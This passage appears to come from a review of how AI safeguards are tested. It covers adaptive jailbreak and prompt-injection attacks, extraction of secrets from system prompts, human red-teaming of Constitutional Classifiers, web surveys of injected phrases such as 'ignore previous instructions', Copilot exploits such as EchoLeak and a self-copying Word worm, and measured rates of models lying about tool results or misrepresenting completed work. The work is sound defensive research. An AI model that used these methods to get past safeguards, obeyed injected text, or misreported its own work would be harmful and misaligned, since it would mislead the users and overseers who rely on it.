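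Two other tests had similar results, with adaptive attacks succeeding less often than the original ones. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), reworded jailbreaks succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the originals. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which limits what an agent may do with its tools. A handmade adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack.

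An adaptive attacker can also leave an attack unchanged, so a strong one should do at least as well as a static attacker. A lower score for the adaptive attacker suggests that the test missed the best available attack. The adaptive test in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) avoids this problem by trying each original injection first and revising it only if it fails.

An attack may also fail because of a problem with the attack method. When *RAISED* (2026) applied an adaptive method to its safeguard and several others, the method received no reward in most configurations, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* reports no score for adaptive attacks, limits its claims to static attacks, and warns that a failed run isn't evidence of robustness.

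### Rules that check the output

Retraining a detector on the attacks that beat it may help only partly. He et al. retrained Qwen3-4B on attacks from one adaptive method. The average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but one type became more successful, and a different adaptive method still succeeded in 40% of cases. An attacker can also repeat the search for successful attacks against any retrained detector (*AutoDojo*, 2026). The most robust systems tested in *AutoDojo* restricted where an agent could get the details of an action, such as the address for an email, instead of trying to recognize malicious text.

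Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about secrets in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They put three secrets in a model's instructions and gave an automated attacker ten attempts per round to extract them. They scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed, and stopped a run when a score reached 0.9 or after 500 rounds. The table covers seven of the nine configurations.

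| Safeguard | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the input with fixed patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the instructions | 277 |
| Output filtering | Not reached in 500 |
| All of these combined | Not reached in 500 |

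The eighth configuration, an unprotected model, failed almost immediately. None of the safeguards in the table had reached 0.9 after 25 rounds, so a test that stopped there would have made all of them look better than they were. The input screen, the only one of these safeguards that detects attacks, failed first.

Output filtering is a fixed rule in the application's code that blocks any response containing text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues reran the two configurations that used it three times each and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. They also measured leaks by searching responses for text from the instructions, so the filter blocked almost exactly what the scorer counted, which makes the zero less surprising. They acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret could get past both the filter and the scorer.

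The ninth configuration combined all the safeguards except the output filter. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.10. Each secret would have added 0.30, so no secrets got out in that run either. Output filtering alone prevented every leak that Deep and colleagues could measure, but their results don't show that it was the only way to protect the secrets.

A rule like this works best when the developer can list in advance exactly what the model must not reveal. Three passwords are easy to list, but dangerous advice is much harder because a model can express it in so many ways.

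### Human red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers by offering outside participants rewards of up to $35,000. Participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

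| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question. Its rate of discovered vulnerabilities per query is about half that of the older system with separate classifiers, but with only two vulnerabilities found, the difference could be due to luck. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about 4.2 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, there would be about a 21% chance of finding two or fewer.

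The hours that participants reported support the same conclusion. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older system let participants get answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one vulnerability in the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours to find. The difference is large, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single success.

For the system with a small classifier followed by a larger one, no participant found a method that got answers to all eight questions in comparable detail. Experts outside the reward programme did find such methods, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the participants had missed a weakness in 569,000 queries that more skilled attackers could find. Participants tested the final system, which starts with a probe, for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of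 work, and it didn't produce answers to all eight questions.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks may fit their safeguards to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red-teaming as well. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through. A benchmark that tests the classifier by itself would miss those bugs no matter how realistic its attacks were.

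### Counting campaigns instead of attempts

One serious vulnerability per 53,000 queries, the older system's rate, sounds rare. But an attacker usually needs only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance q of getting through, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts has a q of 0.01. Over 300 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

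| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the attacker's chance below 5% over 300 attempts, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.98% of them.

But real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. If someone sends the same message 300 times to a detector that always gives the same answer, the last 299 attempts don't raise the chance of success. The 1% may also be an average over different systems. If only one system in 100 has a weakness, persistence doesn't help against the other 99.

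Learning has the opposite effect, because each failure can improve the next attempt. In Deep and colleagues' tests, the safeguards that failed did so suddenly, after a long period of scores near zero. The safeguard that placed security rules at both ends of the instructions had a worst score of 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 after 277. A formula that keeps q constant could not have predicted that increase from the early success rate.

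The share of attempts that succeed can also be misleading. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a safeguard, and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard 2 protected it. The detector probably did not help the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so people who found one had a reason to submit shorter versions, and each version that worked counted as another success.

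Detection is better measured per campaign, meaning all the attempts one attacker makes against one target, than per attempt. If a detector blocks 49 of the 50 attempts in a campaign, its detection rate is 98%, but the attacker has still succeeded. Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with their automated attacker on 29 combinations of task, safeguard and model. The automated attacker succeeded on 69% of the combinations, with up to 800 attempts on each. The best of the three contestants who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, and the contestants together succeeded on all of them.

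A record with no leaks is also weaker evidence when counted by campaign. If Deep and colleagues' 15,000 attacks on the output filter were independent, zero leaks would put the leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But the attacks came from six campaigns, and six failed campaigns only rule out a campaign success rate above about 39% with the same confidence. In this case, knowing how the filter works is better evidence than the count.

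A report of a campaign result should therefore state the attacker's budget, skill, access to feedback and knowledge of the safeguard. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker beat MELON in 76% of cases without knowing how it worked and in 95% when it had a full description.

### How much effort real attackers make

Critics of this kind of testing say that most real attackers never try so hard. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that studies of defences for image classifiers mostly involved abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. They asked researchers to describe attackers with plausible motives and limits.

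In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do. Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. The researchers found no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that they could trace to such an attack. They also examined data on about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades.

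Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by arguing that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, so a safeguard that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. The evidence is limited because an incident database contains only what people noticed and reported. In their own slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

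*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to network intrusion detection, where outsiders can't see a detector's gradients and the systems aren't designed to answer their queries. The argument is weaker for chatbots, which answer anyone's queries.

Attackers can also adapt without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that they could make random changes and keep whichever works best. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker didn't use gradients against the four detectors, and when it beat PromptGuard 2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed about 21 attempts. An ordinary criminal with similar feedback could easily make that many. Getting the feedback may be harder, since someone who hides an injection in a web page usually can't watch a stranger's agent read it. But they could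 practise on their own copy of the product if they know which one the victim uses.

The number of attempts also doesn't capture all the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise, which the query count doesn't measure.

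Since attackers differ this much, each kind of test supports a different claim.

| Test result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Detection rate in a static test | How often the safeguard catches these attacks when nobody changes them |
| An adaptive attack succeeds | An attacker with this access and budget can get through |
| An adaptive attack fails | This particular attacker didn't get through within this budget |
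| Results of human campaigns | How much effort a success took people with these skills and incentives |

To predict how many attackers will succeed, an operator also needs to know how many of them adapt. Suppose 95 of every 100 attackers try one known attack once, while the other five adapt and four of those five succeed. If the detector catches 90% of known attacks, 9.5 + 4 = 13.5 attackers will get through on average. Raising that rate to 98% more than halves the total, to 1.9 + 4 = 5.9. If 50 of the 100 attackers adapt and succeed at the same rate, the same improvement lowers the total only from 45 to 41.

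## What records of real attacks show

Laboratory tests cannot measure how many real attackers adapt or what the rest send, so that evidence has to come from records of real attacks. These records are incomplete. People who look for injections on the web mostly search for phrases they already know. Security researchers publish the attacks that worked, and an operator's alarm log contains only what the detector flagged.

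### A survey of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added matches from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 of the resulting 31,206 candidates as injections. Common Crawl supplied 9,676 of the affected pages, or about 8 per million addresses searched, the prevalence used in the earlier precision example.

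The wording of the injections is very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these cover 95% of the injections. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction to return random numbers. Another 144 templates appear only once.

This repetition makes the collection statistically much smaller than it looks. If a detector gives the same verdict on every copy of a template, the average detection rate is about as uncertain as one from a test with 1 ÷ Σ s² unrelated attacks, where s is each template's share of the collection. The ten templates found on the most pages alone keep that number below 12. Kaur raises the same problem for benchmarks, whose prompts also come in families of paraphrases. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, a benchmark's effective size is its nominal size divided by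 1 + 9 × 0.1, or a little over half the nominal size.

The mix of attacks also depends on whether one counts injections or affected hosts. For each goal, the table gives the share of injections that have it and the share of affected hosts where it appears. The columns add up to more than 100% because an injection can have several goals.

| Goal | Share of injections | Share of hosts |
|---|---|---|
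| Disrupt the AI system | 58% | 91% |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 27% | 88% |
| Identify AI bots | 20% | 12% |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 17% | 6% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 10% | 7% |
| Steal data | 0.1% | 0.5% |

One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, makes up 7% of the injections but appears on half of the hosts. A detector that missed only that template would catch 93% of the injections but still miss an injection on half of the hosts. Neither figure is a good forecast of a particular product's detection rate, which depends on the mix of pages its users' agents read. Most of the hosts came from Censys and Shodan, where Khodayari and colleagues retrieved only pages that matched their phrases, so the right-hand column isn't a fair sample of the web. Injections were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so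 an agent that mostly visits those would encounter fewer injections than average.

### How web injections differ from benchmark attacks

Only 13 of the 15,387 injections try to steal data. By contrast, every attack in InjecAgent either harms the user or exposes private information, and nearly every email in LLMail-Inject tries to make the assistant send a message. BIPIA is closer to the web. Many of its attacks only change the form of an answer. Such attacks can be worth testing even if they look trivial, since one website in the survey asks models to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

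Many of the web injections are defensive. One job advertisement tells AI systems to begin any application they write with "I AM A BOT", so that the employer can spot them. For the applicant using the AI, this is an injection because it diverts the model from the task, but the employer would call it a fair check. Benchmark builders rarely face such cases because they invent both the attacker and the attack, but an operator has to decide whether failing to detect one counts as an error.

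A plain average over InjecAgent's attacks gives almost all its weight to goals that are rare on the public web. Data theft still belongs in benchmarks, because one theft can do more harm than thousands of prank injections.

At first sight, the crudest benchmark attacks are worded most like real ones. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections in these pages directly replace the model's task, and 43% add jailbreak-style language. The pages are closer to the version of InjecAgent in which every attack begins with a command to ignore all previous instructions than to the chatty emails in LLMail-Inject. A filter that matched stock phrases might do quite well on them, although it would look like cheating on a benchmark.

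The biggest difference between real attacks and those in the red-team datasets is where they are placed. About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (information that a server sends along with the page). Headers alone contain 51% of the injections. The share that a human visitor can't see rises to 87% when it includes text hidden on the page, for example by a tiny font or a matching background colour. BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject place their attacks in the text of a document, a tool's output or an email.

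But a detector only checks what the product passes to it. A product that gives its model only the text inside ordinary page elements would receive at most 4,608 of the 15,387 injections. For that product, a benchmark full of header attacks would be less representative than BIPIA, even though most of the web's injections are in headers.

### How often models obeyed

Most of these injections don't work. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 distinct injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. The two closed models, including GPT-5.4, followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs.

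Some of that apparent resistance came from failed runs and from instructions the models never received. Models failed to produce a usable answer in 20% of runs when given a page's full HTML and in 26% when given the server's complete response, usually because the input was too long. Only the complete response included headers, so models given any other format couldn't have obeyed instructions in the headers. The task was also harmless, since a model that only summarizes a page can't send an email or make a payment. Khodayari and colleagues don't claim that agents that can do these things would behave the same way.

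No dedicated detectors were run on the collection, so it provides no detection rate to compare with a benchmark's. The share of runs in which the model's summary mentioned the injection ranged from 5% for small models to 25% for closed ones. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it.

### What a phrase search leaves out

The search is itself a detector, and its detection rate on this collection is 100% because it collected only items that matched one of its phrases. Using the 15,387 injections as a test set would greatly favor detectors that rely on similar phrases.

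The 99% share of direct overrides partly reflects the same selection. Many of the search phrases were commands to ignore or forget earlier instructions, so any page that matched one would count as an override. The list also included phrases for changing the model's role and extracting its context, so the search could have found other kinds of attack, but it found few. It could not have found a polite request hidden in a product review. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and say it may miss implicit, disguised, non-English and previously unseen attacks. They also mention *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which describes existing attacks that the search would miss, such as disguised injections and ones that pages generate dynamically.

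Even with such explicit phrases, about half of the candidates were harmless, including tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Detection was harder than this share suggests, because Khodayari and colleagues accepted all 7,887 header matches as injections by rule. They reasoned, plausibly, that ordinary headers would hardly ever contain such phrases. Of the other 23,319 candidates, they confirmed only 7,500, or 32%. A keyword filter on page text would therefore have been wrong in about two-thirds of its matches.

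A snapshot of the web also overrepresents attacks that stay online. Among the affected Common Crawl pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, which suggests that most of these attackers write an injection once and leave it rather than adapting it. But the archive will probably miss the attackers most likely to be adapting, such as those who post a page for one afternoon or who show the injection only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else.

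### Google's scan and signs of more serious attacks

Google searched Common Crawl too and published the results in 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. Its researchers looked for well-known phrases, used Gemini to check whether each match was out of place in its document, and reviewed the results by hand. As in the other survey, most of the raw matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about security.

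Google sorted the remaining cases by purpose. Some were pranks, such as changing an assistant's tone. Others offered guidance that Google considers benign, such as asking AI summaries to add relevant context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, and some sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data. It also found some commands to delete the user's files, which it thought were unlikely to work.

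The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive, which varies between 2 and 3 billion pages a month. Growth in malicious injections is believable, but the 32% figure is a weak basis for projecting future growth.

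Google judged the attacks unsophisticated and found few signs of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. But a search for "ignore your instructions" would have missed attacks sophisticated enough to avoid that phrase. Google acknowledges that its search might miss uncommon wording and that the archive omits most social media.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a separate search in which the security company Forcepoint found a page with a complete PayPal transaction for an AI agent to carry out. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tools, though neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that, according to research by the security company Proofpoint, criminals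 were advertising injection tools by subscription on closed forums by July 2026. If those tools sell, a 2025 snapshot may soon poorly represent the average attack, because someone who buys a tool doesn't need the skill to write one.

### Harmful requests and ordinary chats

Chatbot requests are harder to survey than web pages because the conversations are private. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The gap between the benchmarks and the chats was about the same whether Kaur measured similarity by shared distinctive words or by a neural model's numerical representation of each prompt, so it probably isn't just a difference in vocabulary.

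Kaur also found that the benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022, on measures of distance between whole collections) as from the chats (0.014 to 0.020). If the measure behaves like ordinary distance, two benchmarks that are far apart can't both be close to the same real attacks, whatever those attacks look like. At least one must be at least half as far from the attacks as the benchmarks are from each other.

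The benchmarks' distance from ordinary chats supports much less because, as Kaur cautions, it doesn't show how far they are from real attacks. Kaur considers building a large public corpus of real attacks a higher priority than expanding the existing benchmarks.

### Attacks that got past deployed safeguards

Published incidents are one of the few ways outsiders can see a deployed detector fail. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an email from an outsider could make Copilot disclose internal data without the victim clicking anything. The attack got past Copilot's prompt-injection classifier, its output filter and a browser policy that restricted what its pages could load.

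Existing benchmarks already contained this general type of attack. BIPIA had included injections in emails since 2023, and InjecAgent had tested attempts to extract private data since 2024. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A change in the mix of attack types therefore can't explain the miss. The classifier failed on one version of a familiar type, so the difference is in the detection rate within that type. Such failures weren't unusual in tests either. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's text classifier missed 40% of the emails that triggered the assistant's email tool, although Copilot may use a different classifier.

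A benchmark for the classifier alone would still have covered only part of the failure, because the output filter also failed. If the filter had worked, the company's data might not have leaked even after the classifier missed the email.

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers at the security company Aim Labs, who reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The vulnerability record (GCVE, 2025) includes a June 2025 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". The case shows that the classifier could miss an attack, but outsiders don't know how many other emails Aim Labs tried first or how many the classifier caught.

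Researchers published more attacks on Copilot in 2026. In January, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) described Reprompt, which took personal details from a user's chat history after the user clicked a link. Endpoint protection (security software on the user's computer) didn't detect the attack, but it mainly looks for malicious programs, so this miss isn't much evidence about injection detectors.

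The same security company, Varonis, disclosed SearchLeak in June. This attack also needed one click, and it could reach emails and authentication codes. The Next Web reports that it worked on the business version of Copilot despite the additional guardrails. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, warned in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) that phishing filters might also have difficulty detecting the attack, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address. The benchmarks described earlier include data theft, but their attacks arrive in a document, a tool's output or a message, not through a link that a user clicks.

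A case from July resembles the benchmarks less. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that make Copilot alter a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, where they can affect the next document. Microsoft issued two fixes, but they didn't close the flaw. BIPIA and InjecAgent test whether an injection works once, so they wouldn't measure the copying even if they contained the same instructions.

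The reports continued into December, when *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered three similar methods under the name ReLeak. Researchers have good reasons to examine Copilot closely, because it is widely used in companies and has access to valuable data, so this list does not show that it is less safe than its competitors. Only the EchoLeak account identifies an injection detector among the safeguards that failed, so there is very little public evidence about what deployed detectors miss.

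### Why incident reports and alarm logs disagree

Sources differ on what counts as an "incident". WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) says there was no public evidence of active exploitation when Varonis disclosed the flaw. *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, says the attack directly caused harm. A count of real attacks based on the monitor would include this one, though it may have happened only in a demonstration.

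A bigger problem is that incident reports mainly cover attacks that succeeded. Suppose attackers send 1,000 injections to a product in a month, and its detector catches 700. Suppose also that the public eventually hears about 20% of the misses, because victims complain or investigators find the cause, but only 1% of the catches, because companies seldom announce attacks they blocked. The operator's alarm log has the opposite bias, since it contains all 700 catches and none of the misses.

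| Record | Caught | Missed | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Incident reports | 7 | 60 | 10% |
| Alarm log, after review | 700 | 0 | 100% |
| Log and incident reports combined | 700 | 60 | 92% |

Combining the records doesn't give the true rate, because 240 misses appear in neither. To find those, an operator would have to search traffic that raised no alarm.

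If d is the true detection rate, c the chance that a catch becomes public and m the chance that a miss does, then

apparent rate in incident reports = (d × c) ÷ (d × c + (1 − d) × m)

This equals d only if catches and misses are equally likely to become public. If the reporting chances stayed the same, a better detector that caught 900 of the 1,000 attacks would appear to catch 31%. Incident reports would still rank the two detectors correctly if reporting was the same for both, whereas both would score 100% in the alarm log. For researchers' disclosures such as EchoLeak, c is practically zero, because attacks that the classifier blocks aren't named or covered in the news.

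Incident reports also give a distorted picture of which attacks get through. Of the 300 misses, say 100 make the assistant behave strangely and 200 quietly steal data. If people notice half of the strange cases and 5% of the thefts, the reports will contain 50 strange cases and 10 thefts. Theft makes up two thirds of the misses but a sixth of the reports.

Trends can also mislead. If attackers change their wording and the detector then catches only 500 of the next month's 1,000 attacks, logged alarms will fall from 700 to 500. A manager could easily conclude that there were fewer attacks. Google's 32% rise is open to similar doubt, because a phrase search can't distinguish an increase in attacks from wider use of the listed phrases among attackers.

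These biases can pass into synthetic datasets, because developers use known attacks to make new ones. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini in Gmail and Docs. Staff catalogue attacks from red teams, automated testing, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public disclosures. A program then generates variants of these attacks. Google uses the variants to retrain its defences and to measure them by running simulated attacks with and without a defence.

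That comparison is a sound way to tell whether a change helps against the catalogued attacks. Google keeps separate examples for training and validation, but Gavish doesn't say whether all variants of one attack stay on the same side of the split. If they don't, the validation score will partly measure how well the defences recognize attacks they have already trained on. Red-teaming has an advantage over incident data because it can add attacks that victims haven't reported. But the 240 unnoticed misses in the example could enter the catalogue only if a tester independently came up with the same attacks.

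## Studies that compare test results with deployment outcomes

Incident reports can show that a safeguard failed, but not whether a test would have predicted how often. To check that, an evaluator has to record a forecast before seeing the outcome, since it is easy to find a benchmark that agrees with a known result. The evaluator also has to measure performance the same way after release, because a change in how people label attacks can look like a change in performance. Finally, the forecast has to be compared with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the detection rate will stay the same. If a benchmark predicts that a new detector will catch 84% of attacks and it catches 80%, the forecast is off by four percentage points. But if the old detector caught 81%, the baseline is off by only one point and requires no test.

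A brief search of 2026 preprints found no study that did all this for a prompt-attack detector. OpenAI has done most of it for the rate at which its models misbehave.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method they call deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
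2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader (a language model that labels each reply) and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

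The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The 20 categories include hateful content, help with violent crime, and lying about what a tool returned. The researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, other companies' applications and chats with file attachments, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

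Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered a forecast on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the method and registered a new forecast on 20 April. They didn't look at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't fit the forecast to them, but the main result isn't strictly a pre-release forecast.

They compared the simulation with two other prediction methods. One assumed that each rate would be the same as for the previous model. The other used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave. Like many red-team datasets, it consists of hard cases and is not meant to represent ordinary use. It covers nine of the 20 categories.

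### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. The table also includes the cases with smaller changes.

| Size of the real change | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
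| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose or fell. On the other ten large changes, Challenging Prompts was right seven times and the simulation nine. Much of the simulation's overall lead therefore comes from extremism, where the prompts were too easy to reveal any change.

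Neither method did much better than chance for small changes. This matters less because few release decisions depend on whether a rate rises from 11 to 13 per 100,000 replies.

### Predicting the rates themselves

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that predicts higher rates for the common kinds than for the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

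Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. These five categories show how much the simulation's accuracy varied (rates are per 100,000 replies).

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
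| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as though it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

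The overall comparison depends heavily on a few common categories. The simulation appeared to outperform the no-change forecast until Williams and colleagues found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8. But a no-change forecast is bound to do poorly on categories selected because they changed, and a developer can't know before release which categories those will be.

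The simulation also predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The evidence for a real difference is borderline (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues don't treat this comparison as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecast after seeing the outcomes. With the original pre-release forecasts, p was 0.13.

### Where the errors came from

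To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of real GPT-5.4 conversations as well as on the older GPT-5.2 ones. This gives a middle term, as in the split between attack mix and detection rates:

forecast ÷ actual = (rate on old openings ÷ rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings ÷ actual)

If the simulated rate is 12 on old openings and 10 on new ones, and the actual rate is 20, then the forecast of 12 is 0.6 times the actual rate. The change in what users ask multiplies the forecast by 1.2, and the difference between the simulator and the real product multiplies it by 0.5, so the two errors partly cancel.

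The largest errors came mostly from the simulator. If it had copied the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A detector's test results can be wrong for the same reason if the test uses plain text but the product gives the detector web pages, tool results or very long files.

Reproducing the product in a test is hardest for agents, because an unreleased model can't safely send real emails or edit live code. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code,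 past tool responses and read-only network services.

In a typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was updating the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suspect that sampling only the most recent conversations would have been better than sampling from a longer period.

### Using public conversations instead

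Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a dataset of chats from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. With 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. Anthropic's classifiers had errors of a similar size. With thresholds set on WildChat, they refused less production traffic than intended, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

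WildChat also correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would do better. This is better than guessing, but a poor basis for choosing between similar models. Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to identify deception and similar misbehaviour. Without the reasoning, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

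A forecast that is off by a factor of 2.44 may be tolerable for a rare event. If the forecast is 10 bad replies per 100,000 and the actual number is 24, both rates are low. But if a detector misses 10% of attacks in a benchmark and 24% in deployment, the operator may need another safeguard.

### Models can tell tests from real use

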